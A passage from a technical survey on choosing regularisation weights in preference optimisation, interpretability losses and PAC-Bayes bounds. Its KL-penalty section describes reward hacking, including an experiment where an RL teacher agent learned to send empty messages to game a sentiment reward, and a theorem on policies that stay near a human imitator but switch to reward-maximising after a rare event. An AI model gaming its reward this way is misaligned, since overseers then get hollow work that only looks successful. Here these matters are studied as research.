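Many developers train on a fixed set of human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. DPO inverts the exponential formula for the best KL-regularised policy to express the reward of an answer as β · log(policy/reference) plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the comparisons.

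*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) repeats an argument by Azar and others that the DPO loss can cancel the KL penalty. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the best DPO policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With p = 0.9 and β = 0.5, this factor is 81. With p = 1, it is infinite for every β, so B's probability relative to A's goes to zero. Real data can easily produce p = 1, because a dataset with one label for each pair records a preference of 100% even where people would have split 80 to 20.

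Azar and others proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability of winning a comparison as the reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its optimum, the reference policy multiplied by exp(win probability/β) and rescaled. A win probability can't exceed one, so every factor is finite. For a pair with one label, IPO aims to multiply the odds by exp(1/(2β)), or 148 at β = 0.1. (Some papers define β the other way round. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) the KL weight is 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

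A finite optimum on the training pairs doesn't protect abilities that the pairs don't cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on unrelated conversations, with either DPO or IPO, considerably lowered scores on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, identify a problem that remains even when the preferences are noisy. The comparisons contain little information about answers that the reference policy rarely gives, but a KL penalty still lets the policy give them high probability. (This is a different team from the one that trained reasoning models with several values of β.)

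In their example, the reference policy gives one ordinary answer half the time, and that answer has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One of them has a true reward of 1, and the other has a true reward of 0, as do all the remaining answers. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that the data contain neither rare answer, and the learner may then rank the rare answer with zero reward as the best. The table shows the true reward after this mistake under a KL penalty and under Huang and colleagues' penalty, which adds χ² to KL.

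| β | KL | χ² plus KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless answer 96% of the time. The exponential formula multiplies that answer's odds relative to the ordinary one by exp(0.5/β), about 22,000, which outweighs the starting ratio of 1 to 1,000. Under the combined penalty, an answer's probability grows only in rough proportion to 1/β. A KL weight of about 0.15 would give 0.47 here, so a careful search could find a tolerable value. Huang and colleagues' appendix contains a more elaborate example in which no KL weight does well.

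Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio z = policy/reference with z + log z. For any policy one might compare with, let C be one plus its χ² divergence from the reference policy. With high probability, χPO falls short of that policy's true reward by at most a constant times

√(C/n) + β · C + 1/(β · n)

This simplified form leaves out factors for the size of the policy class and the range of the rewards. The proof uses the fact that a reward model's error can be about √(1 + χ²) times as large on another policy's answers as on the reference policy's, and the penalty lowers the objective for policies where this increase is large. DPO has no such guarantee, and the amount of data it needs depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

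The theorem requires β to follow a schedule, much like the one for two-part codes, because the middle term never shrinks when β is fixed. The best β is proportional to 1/√(nC), which depends on the policy used for comparison. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids this dependence but makes the middle term proportional to C/√n, which is larger than the √(C/n) from the best β. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data. The weight on the KL part of the penalty hardly matters, and they prove the same guarantee for any value above zero and up to the χ² weight. The guarantee also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the policy class contains the target, and its constant grows exponentially with the largest reward.

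In the χPO experiment, a one-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise online posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, DPO won 55.8% of comparisons and χPO won 56.5%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, DPO won 38% and χPO won 48%. At β = 0.005, DPO won 15% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed between 50% and 53%. The same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO and kept its policy much closer to the reference policy, so the stronger penalty explains part of the difference. The experiment shows that a badly chosen β harms χPO less than DPO, but χPO's best result was hardly better than DPO's.

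### What an imitator of humans leaves possible

The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which is a model trained to imitate people. A policy can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people, a problem examined in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches them. KL(people, imitator) is then only 0.01 nats, so the imitator scores very well on the measure used to train it. A policy identical to the imitator pays no penalty at any β, but KL(policy, people) is infinite.

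The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives every computable model of human behaviour a prior of 2^−L, where L is the length of the model's program in bits. If adding the instruction "after event E, maximise the reward" to a model takes 20 bits, the new model's prior is about a millionth of the old one's. Both models make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change this ratio. A policy that switches to maximising the reward after E therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in total, however long it runs.

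More human data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, so the theorem doesn't give a threshold for language models, but it does describe a mechanism that one can look for.

They looked for it by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. A fixed KL weight was hard to tune. The agent never learned if the weight was high, and if it was low, the agent ignored the penalty after finding a strategy with a high reward. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

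The agent learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and Mixtral readily continues a run of empty messages because the pattern is simple. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the KL divergence, and later ones added almost none. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teaching over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 89%. With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had an equal or larger share of empty replies. A low KL divergence per token therefore provides little assurance when the text is long.

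Cohen and colleagues argue that human teachers would behave like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, the frequency that 10 nats would allow. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it. The experiment also doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence is a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

Making the imitator pessimistic restores a guarantee. A pessimistic imitator keeps every model of human behaviour that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%, the imitator uses 70% and 10%. It asks a human for help the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. KL(policy, imitator) is then at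 least as large as KL(policy, people), so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second.

With suitable settings, the true model stays in the plausible set with high probability if it was among the initial candidates. Any policy with a finite KL penalty then assigns zero probability to actions that people would never take. Rare actions can still become likely, since a KL budget of 10 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

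### Measuring whether a given weight protects

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the range of useful KL weights is often narrow. Huang and colleagues' DPO runs went from a small gain to near-total failure when β fell by a factor of ten. In the 2026 study that tried several values of β on reasoning models, the only weight that prevented a collapse also stopped all progress. A program checked the answers in that study, so the collapse didn't require a flawed reward model, and a fall in quality at low β doesn't by itself prove reward hacking.

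The exponential formula helps explain why the range is narrow. Suppose the reference policy produces some worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it one point above ordinary answers. Its odds rise by a factor of exp(1/β). The target gives this answer about 1% of the time at β = 0.11 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. To tell whether a weight protects against a particular flaw, one therefore needs to know the flaw's probability under the reference policy and the size of the error in its score.

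To check for flaws that nobody has found yet, one can have trusted raters score a large sample of the reference policy's answers and then weight each answer by exp(proxy reward/β). The weighted average of the trusted scores estimates the target's true reward at any β, before any training. But the estimate gets less reliable quickly as the target moves away from the reference policy. If χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the reference policy, n weighted answers are about as informative as n/(1 + χ²) unweighted ones. With 16,000 answers, that is at most 800 for a target 3 nats away and fewer than one for a target 10 nats away.

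At larger distances, the only direct test is to train at the chosen β and have the raters compare the trained policy's answers with the reference policy's. These judgements must be separate from those used to train the reward model. The test needs several runs, because one run in five failed at Laidlaw and colleagues' best KL weight. Each run should last as long as the real training will, because DPO at β = 0.05 was ahead of its baseline after one pass through the data but well behind after four.

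## Whether tuned interpretability losses still measure what they were derived to measure

Trusted raters can check whether a KL weight protected a policy. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a trained network computes its outputs, have no such check, because nobody knows the right explanation of a large network in advance. They rely instead on the general standard that an explanation should be accurate and short. A list of what every neuron does is accurate but far too long to be useful. Minimum description length measures shortness in bits, and deriving a loss from it also determines the weights on the loss's terms.

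### Counting the bits in an explanation

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues derive such a loss in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes a network's parameters as a sum of C components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. A component's attribution on an input estimates how much that component affects the network's output for that input.

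Suppose it takes α bits to record one attribution. Recording all of them takes Cα bits per input. If few components matter, it is cheaper to list only those, with log₂ C bits to name each one and α bits for its attribution. Components also differ in complexity, which APD measures by rank. A matrix of rank one is a single column multiplied by a single row, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such pieces. The pieces of a component share one name, so each active component costs, in bits,

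log₂ C + α · rank

With C = 1,024 and α = 8, two rank-one pieces that always act together take 36 bits to describe as separate components and 26 bits as a single component.

In this derivation α is a precision, but Braun and colleagues use it to set the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, the optimal solution is a single component containing the whole network. As α rises, merging improves the objective only for pieces that nearly always act together, and in the limit every component has rank one.

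The components must also add up to the original network, so the loss includes a faithfulness term, the squared difference between their sum and the original parameters. This term is not measured in bits. Assuming a precision for the parameters would convert it into bits and fix its weight, but APD instead uses two free weights, one on the number of active components, which absorbs log₂ C, and one on their total rank. If the components add up exactly, leaving them free does little harm, because only the ratio of the two weights matters, and it still expresses α in units of log₂ C.

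### What the trained loss contains

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, and neither a count nor a rank does, so APD replaces both. It fixes the average number of active components, k, in advance and keeps the ones with the largest attributions, which it estimates from gradients. It then replaces the count with a penalty on the difference between the outputs of this reduced network and those of the original, so this term now measures output error.

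APD replaces a matrix's rank with the sum of its singular values, each raised to a power p of at most 1. The singular values are the sizes of the matrix's rank-one pieces, so the sum depends on how large the pieces are as well as how many there are. With p = 0.9, a matrix with two pieces of size 0.1 scores 0.25 and a matrix with one piece of size 4 scores 3.5, so the loss treats the rank-two matrix as simpler. Some experiments also add a term for matching the network's hidden activations, which has no counterpart in the code.

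The table gives the loss weights for four toy networks. The last column is the α that these weights would imply if the loss terms still measured component counts and ranks.

| Toy network | C | Faithfulness | Output error | Simplicity | Implied α (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 50 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| One hidden layer | 130 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 70 |
| Two hidden layers | 200 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 27 |
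| Hand-coded functions | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A range from 2 to 70 bits is implausible for a precision, so these weights no longer have their original meaning. APD found roughly the right mechanisms in these networks, but the team knew what to look for and often needed extensive tuning to find it. The experiments therefore show that a suitable setting exists, but not that anyone could recognise it without already knowing the mechanisms.

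The choice of k also affected the result. In the network with one hidden layer, each of 100 input features is active 1% of the time, so an input should need one component on average. With k = 1.28, APD spread the computation for some features over several components, while with k = 1, more components handled two features each.

### Five losses for a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use and an average of 205 were active at each token. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should not change the model's output. Training tests this with random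 removals and with adversarial removals, which are chosen to change the output as much as possible.

The loss has five terms, two of which the code combines:

| Term | Weight | Final value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the parameters | 10,000,000 | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |
| KL divergence after random removals | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| KL divergence after adversarial removals | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
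| Total importance, plus half the frequency penalty | 0.0002 | 1,102 | 0.22 |

Squared error in the parameters, multiplied by ten million, makes up 24.0 of the 24.6 total, and the total is not a description length in any unit.

The frequency penalty comes from an argument about bits. Storing a subcomponent with b bits per number leaves an error proportional to 2^−b. The resulting damage adds up over every token that uses the subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents need more precision. If the damage grows with the square of the error, each fourfold increase in use requires one more bit per number. This leads to a penalty proportional to the number of uses times the logarithm of that number. The argument supports the logarithm but doesn't determine the penalty's weight, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the term largely by experiment.

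The effective weight also depends on the batch size, because the logarithm contains the number of uses in one batch. Doubling the batch adds about one to the logarithm. At the weights in the table, this has the same effect as raising the importance weight by half.

The team set the weights by trial and error, following a recipe it also recommends to others. The two KL weights stay at 0.5. The weight on the parameters is raised tenfold at a time until the subcomponents together reproduce the model almost perfectly. If the importance weight is too high, the outputs no longer match, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active. The frequency weight starts at half the importance weight. If it is too low, some subcomponents do several unrelated jobs.

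A literal count of bits would work badly here because the shortest message would name no subcomponents at all. Naming one of 10,000 subcomponents takes about 13 bits, or 9.2 nats, but the model's prediction for a token improves on a uniform guess by only about 8.1 nats. At the weights in the table, a subcomponent that is important 1,000 times in a batch incurs a penalty of about 0.0012 nats per use, thousands of times less than the literal count. The weight sets the trade-off between output error and subcomponent use, much like β in the rate–distortion reading of an autoencoder.

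Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, but even restoring the exact number of bits would give only the description length of the parameters in use, which they call "merely a proxy measure." They add that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

### Comparing decompositions found at different weights

The subcomponents can also form larger components. To group them, Bushnaq and colleagues return to the formula in bits, log₂ k + α · rank, where k is now the number of groups. Suppose two rank-one pieces are in use equally often, and each matters a fraction c of the time when the other does. Merging them then saves bits if

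α < (c/(1 − c)) · log₂(k)/2

With 10,000 groups, α = 1 merges pieces that act together more than 13% of the time, and α = 60 merges only those that do so more than 90% of the time. The number of mechanisms in a network therefore has no meaning without α. Two decompositions may still agree if the coarser one simply merges groups from the finer one, which is easy to check. (The team rarely needed this step, and did not tune α carefully.)

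Decompositions trained with different loss weights can be compared on each measurement separately, but not on total loss. If one decomposition uses fewer subcomponents and reproduces the outputs more accurately, it is better on both measurements whatever the weights. If each is better on one measurement, the choice depends on how much output error matters relative to the number of subcomponents.

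Even the output error depends on a setting, the number of steps the adversary spends searching for harmful removals. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changes the output a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but not complete robustness, since an unrestricted adversary could combine many small, individually harmless effects to change the output.

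A badly chosen weight can also produce subcomponents that don't match any real part of the network. In an earlier version of the method, a high importance weight split subcomponents unnecessarily. Preventing the code from multiplying a subcomponent by a negative number later removed most of this splitting. So a change that appears when someone raises a weight may come from the training procedure rather than the network.

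### Watanabe's exponent

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a trained network without splitting it into parts. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a count of bits. Some parameter settings near the trained ones have a loss within ε of the minimum. The smaller the share of the neighbourhood these settings fill, the more bits it takes to specify them. For small ε this share is roughly proportional to ε^LLC, so halving ε takes LLC more bits. The LLC is 1 for the loss x² + y², and 1/4 for x²y⁴, which is zero along both axes. In a regular statistical model it is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are "singular", meaning their parameters can change in many ways without affecting the output, and this lowers the LLC.

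To estimate the coefficient, they use a theorem from Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. It concerns the free energy, the negative log marginal likelihood, which is usually expensive to compute. Let M(η) be the total training loss averaged over the posterior with exponent η. The free energy is the average of M(η) over all η from 0 to 1. M falls as η rises, so it equals the free energy at exactly one exponent. For a large number of examples n, the leading terms are

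free energy ≈ lowest loss + LLC · log n

M(η) ≈ lowest loss + LLC/η

and the two agree at η = 1/log n, whatever the model. In the coin example with ten tosses, 1/log n is 0.43 and M is 6.99, fairly close to the free energy of 7.19. At η = 1, M is only 6.55. The theorem doesn't recommend this posterior for forecasts. It identifies the exponent at which one average reveals the free energy.

Lau and colleagues rearrange the second formula to get their estimator:

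LLC ≈ η · (M(η) − training loss of the trained network)

The estimator uses η = 1/log n, about 0.09 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and adds a penalty that keeps the sampled parameters near the trained ones. Its estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the exact values are known from theory.

The theorem is less likely to apply to ordinary networks, because Watanabe assumes a condition that can fail when a model is both singular and misspecified, as a neural network trained on real data probably is. The estimator also replaces the loss at the best parameters with the loss at the fitted ones. Watanabe warns against this because the difference can be large in singular models, though the replacement did no visible harm in the linear networks.

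### What survives a different exponent

The theorem also covers η = c/log n for any positive constant c. The estimate converges to the same LLC as long as the formula uses the same η throughout, so with unlimited data the choice of c changes neither the absolute values nor the rankings. Convergence is very slow because the random error can shrink as slowly as 1/√(log n). At that rate, going from 50,000 examples to 2.5 billion would reduce the error by only about 30%. The theorem does not cover a fixed exponent such as η = 1, because its proof requires η to approach zero as the data grow.

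In *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, Takio and Suzuki (2025) discuss a related estimator of Watanabe's that compares M at two exponents. They say that its estimates are highly sensitive to the exponents and that there is no established criterion for choosing them. Their own estimator keeps Watanabe's 1/log n but replaces the lowest loss with the training loss of the ordinary Bayesian forecasts. In simulations with simple models, it had lower bias and variance than two earlier methods.

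With a fixed amount of data, a change of exponent can alter the ranking of two networks as well as their absolute values. Suppose the loss is quadratic around the trained parameters, and γ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the samples nearby. A direction with curvature h then adds

½ · nηh/(nηh + γ)

to the estimate. Let network A have ten very steep directions, and let network B have four very steep ones and twelve shallow ones with nh = 5γ. With 50,000 examples and η = 1/log n, the estimates are 5.0 for A and 3.9 for B. At η = 1 they are 5.0 and 7.0, so the order reverses. Changing γ can reverse it too, because only the ratio of nη to γ matters.

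The true LLC of ResNet18, an image classifier, is unknown, so Lau and colleagues rank networks that differ in a single training setting by their estimated LLC. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss was zero in every run. Seeing the same pattern for three settings is decent evidence that the ranking measures something real. The evidence would be stronger if the order also held at several exponents.

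### Judging the tools by what they reveal

Interpretability tools can be defended by their results even if their loss weights no longer have their original meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for robustness, suggesting that a decomposition only needs to withstand the removals people are likely to make in practice. They also edited by hand a subcomponent that seemed to deal only with emoticons, to make the model continue emoticons with the letter "o". The edit had some side effects and did not perform as well as LoRA, a standard method that trains a small update to a network. They also chose the task because it suited their method, so the result is only a proof of concept.

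In a better test, researchers would fix the weights first, then use the decomposition to predict the effects of edits not used in training or tuning. They would compare these predictions with those from a simpler method, such as studying single neurons. Repeating the test with each weight halved and doubled would show how much the conclusions depend on the tuning. Toy networks with known mechanisms would also help, provided the researchers tune the weights on some networks and test them on others.

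Researchers could rank a new set of networks by LLC at several exponents and use each ranking to predict the order of the networks' test accuracies before measuring them. If the ranking changes with the exponent, a correct prediction at one exponent is weak evidence, because it could easily be luck.

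## Whether a weight can be tuned on data without losing the guarantee

Choosing a weight by trial and error can undermine a guarantee in two ways. The theorem may not cover the chosen value, as with the ELBO when the KL weight β is below 1. Or the theorem may cover every value, but only if the user fixes the value before seeing the data.

The second problem arises only for guarantees that hold with some probability. The ELBO and the formula for the best KL-regularised policy hold for every dataset at the weights they cover, so how the weight was chosen doesn't matter. But a PAC-Bayes bound may fail on a small fraction ε of datasets, and a search for the γ with the lowest bound can end on a value for which the bound is false.

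### How γ enters a PAC-Bayes bound

The proof of the bound in Alquier's tutorial shows where γ comes from. Take one fixed predictor h with a loss between 0 and C, and let gap(h) be its true loss minus its average loss on n training examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, any positive γ satisfies

average of exp(γ · gap(h)) ≤ exp(γ²C²/(8n))

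where the average runs over random draws of the training data. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so the inequality still holds after averaging over predictors drawn from the prior. The identity behind the exponential formula then replaces the logarithm of the average over the prior with a maximum over all distributions q:

average of exp(max over q of [γ · (expected gap under q) − KL(q, prior)] − γ²C²/(8n)) ≤ 1

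A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − ε the exponent is at most log(1/ε), and dividing by γ gives

expected true loss ≤ expected training loss + γC²/(8n) + (KL(q, prior) + log(1/ε))/γ

for every q at once. The constant γ is there from the first line, and the argument favours no particular value. Pitas and Arbel make the same point when they call the temperature inherent in the derivation.

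The maximum over q is inside the average, so a single probability statement covers every q, including one chosen after looking at the data. But the maximum is not taken over γ, so changing γ changes the quantity being averaged, and with it the set of datasets on which the bound fails.

### What it costs to search for γ

The weight can be tuned on the data if the user fixes a list of M candidate values in advance and applies the bound to each with a failure probability of ε/M. The chance that any of the M bounds fails is then at most ε, so the user can pick the value with the lowest bound. The only change to the formula is that log(1/ε) becomes log(M/ε).

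With 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, ε = 0.05 and γ = 50,000, the last term of the bound for one candidate is (5,000 + 3.0)/50,000, or about 0.1001. For 100 candidates, it is (5,000 + 7.6)/50,000, or about 0.1002.

The search loosens the guarantee more when the KL divergence is small. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally probable classifiers and 10,000 examples, the margin above the training error was 2.4 percentage points at γ = 960. Allowing for 100 candidates raises it to 2.9 points.

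The search finds the γ with the lowest bound, but that γ may not give the best weight for training. Alquier warns that if the bound is loose, using this γ to set the weight on the KL term will probably work poorly in practice.

### Certifying a network after training

The KL weight used in training doesn't have to match the γ in the bound. The bound holds for every q, so one can train with any KL weight, or none, and compute a certificate afterwards. The prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, and γ must be fixed in advance or chosen from a list with the correction above applied.

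The certificate applies to a randomised network, with parameters drawn from q, because a single setting of continuous parameters has an infinite KL divergence from a normal prior. The divergence grows as q becomes narrower than the prior. If q has the same centre as the prior but a tenth of its standard deviation, each parameter adds 1.8 nats. A million parameters add 1.8 million nats, far too many for a useful certificate from 50,000 examples. The certificate for a very cold posterior can therefore be valid but allow an error rate of nearly 100%.

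The choice of bound matters more than the price of the search. For classification errors, Pitas and Arbel use a bound from Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*:

true error ≤ (1 − exp(−γx/n)) / (1 − exp(−γ/n))

where x is the training error plus (KL(q, prior) + log(1/ε))/γ. Another bound, which appears in work by van Elst and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning*, has no free constant at all:

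kl(training error, true error) ≤ (KL(q, prior) + log(2√n/ε))/n

Here kl is the KL divergence between two coins whose biases are the two error rates. The table shows the three bounds for a randomised network with a training error of 2% and the same KL divergence, ε and number of examples as before.

| Bound | γ | True error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Alquier | 50,000 | 24.5% |
| Alquier | 44,700 (best) | 24.4% |
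| Catoni | 50,000 | 17.9% |
| Catoni | 108,000 (best) | 15.1% |
| No free constant | – | 15.1% |

Searching 100 values of γ for the fourth row adds only about 0.01 percentage points.

Pitas and Arbel computed Catoni's bound for networks trained on four image datasets. They trained on one part of the data and centred both the prior and the posterior on the resulting parameters, which removes what is often the largest part of the KL divergence. They fixed the prior variance at 0.1, set the width of the posterior and evaluated the bound on a separate validation set, for many values of the exponent η. Both the bound and the test error fell as η rose on all four datasets.

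They suggest this explains why cold posteriors do well. Some of the agreement is automatic, though, because the bound contains the validation error of the same randomised network. Each point on their curves is a bound for one γ fixed in advance, so choosing the γ with the lowest bound would require the correction for M candidates. They also concede that PAC-Bayes bounds are more often loose than tight.

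Another of their experiments suggests that a tuned exponent may not carry over to a new training run. They trained ten networks on each collection and built a posterior around each network. The ten networks had similar training and test errors, but at some exponents their posteriors had quite different test errors, even with the same data, prior and exponent.

A certificate can also fail for reasons unrelated to the weight. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar study contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place two altered copies of an image close together and other images further away. The standard proof requires the losses to be independent. Training compares each image with the others in its batch, so losses within a batch depend on one another. Treating each batch as one example restores independence, but 50,000 images in batches of 250 then count as only 200 examples. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar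 prove bounds that allow for the dependence, and on CIFAR-10 their certificates are much tighter than those from earlier work.

### Choosing η by predicting one observation at a time

SafeBayes, the method Grünwald and van Ommen use to find a small enough η for a wrong model, needs no separate validation set. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (Pitas and Arbel, 2022) summarises it as minimising the risk of each new observation given the earlier ones. For each candidate η between 0 and 1, SafeBayes computes the posterior from the first i − 1 observations, measures the loss on observation i, and adds up these losses over all i. It then picks the η with the smallest total.

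The version Wu and Martin tested averages the hypotheses' losses instead of taking the loss of their averaged forecast. Suppose two equally probable hypotheses give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their averaged forecast is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.69, but the average of their separate losses is 1.20. The total therefore penalises a posterior whose hypotheses disagree, even if their average predicts well. Posteriors of this kind caused the trouble in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions.

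Pitas and Arbel point out that the PAC-Bayes bound behind SafeBayes applies to an average of the successive posteriors rather than the final one. The search also considers only η ≤ 1, so it can never select a cold posterior, which requires η > 1.

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing η. They wanted 95% posterior intervals that contain the best parameter value 95% of the time, which SafeBayes was not designed to produce. Syring and Martin (2019) designed their method for this purpose. It resamples the data many times, builds an interval from each resample, and adjusts η until 95% of the intervals contain the original estimate. Of the other two methods, one matches the information gained from the data to a reference value, and the other does the same with the spread of the posterior.

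All four methods worked well when the model was only slightly wrong. In a linear regression where noise size depended strongly on one input, only Syring and Martin's method kept coverage near 95%. The posterior means were about equally accurate under all four, so the choice of η mainly affected the stated uncertainty.

Another test estimated how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. With a badly wrong logistic model, all four methods did poorly, because tuning η could not make up for a model that estimated the wrong threshold. Wu and Martin then replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts how often a threshold misclassifies a patient. With this loss, Syring and Martin's method reached 95% coverage, while SafeBayes chose too large an η and sometimes fell far short. Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved that the coverage is correct, even for the best method.

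These methods also take a lot of computation. With 400 observations and ten values of η, SafeBayes can require computing 4,000 posteriors. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, consider such repeated computation impractical for deep networks. They treat the temperature as one more model parameter and fit it by maximum likelihood together with the others, then sample from the posterior once. On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, the fitted temperature gave 92.8% accuracy, the same as the best of nine temperatures in a grid search, compared with 88.4% at T = 1. The method was about eight times faster than the grid search on the larger classification networks. They support it with a proof for linear regression, but have no guarantee for neural networks in general.

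### Testing each candidate on held-out data

A different approach is to set a limit on the risk first and accept only the weights that demonstrably meet it. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a family of methods that do this with hypothesis tests. The user chooses a limit, such as an error rate of 10%, and collects data not used in training. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the probability that a candidate with a true error rate of exactly 10% would make no more mistakes than this one did.

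With 20 candidates, some may pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the acceptable probability of failure equally among them. If this probability is 10%, each candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.10/20, or 0.005. On 1,000 held-out examples, each candidate can then make at most about 75 mistakes, compared with 87 if it were tested alone.

Then, with a probability of at least 90%, every candidate that passes has a true error of at most 10% on new data from the same distribution. The user can choose among them by any criterion, such as speed or the lowest held-out error. The method can fail to certify any candidate, even when some meet the limit.

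The guarantee no longer holds if the data change, so a model certified on school mathematics may exceed the limit on university problems. The guarantee also covers only the measured risk. A low rate of wrong answers, for example, does not show how often the model insults its users. For a policy trained on a proxy reward, the held-out scores must come from trusted raters, as with the reward bound that can be checked after training.

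Farzaneh and Simeone concentrate on settings that users can change after training, such as the threshold at which a classifier declines to answer. The same test works for training weights if someone trains a model at each of the 20 values and keeps the test data separate. But it certifies the 20 trained models rather than the weights, so a second run at an accepted KL weight produces a new, untested model.

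### Grid search and the test set

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, call ordinary grid search unprincipled and say that it comes with no performance guarantee. That is too harsh for a finite grid scored on separate data. By a theorem in Alquier's tutorial, with probability at least 1 − ε, every one of M fixed models has a true error at most

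√(log(M/ε)/(2n))

above its error on n held-out examples. For nine temperatures, 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this margin is 1.6 percentage points. Grid search can therefore have a guarantee, but people usually report the winner's score without the margin.

Le and colleagues prove a guarantee for choosing one set of weights to use on many similar problems. Suppose the problems are drawn at random from one distribution, and the weights are those with the lowest average validation loss on the problems seen so far. With enough problems, the expected loss on a new one is then close to the best achievable with any fixed weights. The results cover methods such as regression with several penalty terms. The theory assumes that training finds an exact minimum, which people who train deep networks can't count on.

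The common warning against choosing settings on the test set concerns the same kind of luck. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much harm this does by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two with images or simple signals and three with language. For each benchmark, they took eight architectures and repeated the experiment 30 times with new data splits, trying 30 random configurations each time. They then compared the test accuracy of the configuration that scored best on the test set with that of the one that scored best on a validation set. The table gives the range over the eight architectures, in percentage points.

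| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 |

The gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the standard deviation in 35 of the 40 cases. When every architecture was tuned this way, the rankings barely changed. One neighbouring pair swapped places on MRPC and another on CoLA, and the best architecture stayed the same on every benchmark. But when only one architecture was tuned on the test set, it overtook a competitor in 18 of the 40 cases, by Fregonara and colleagues' count.

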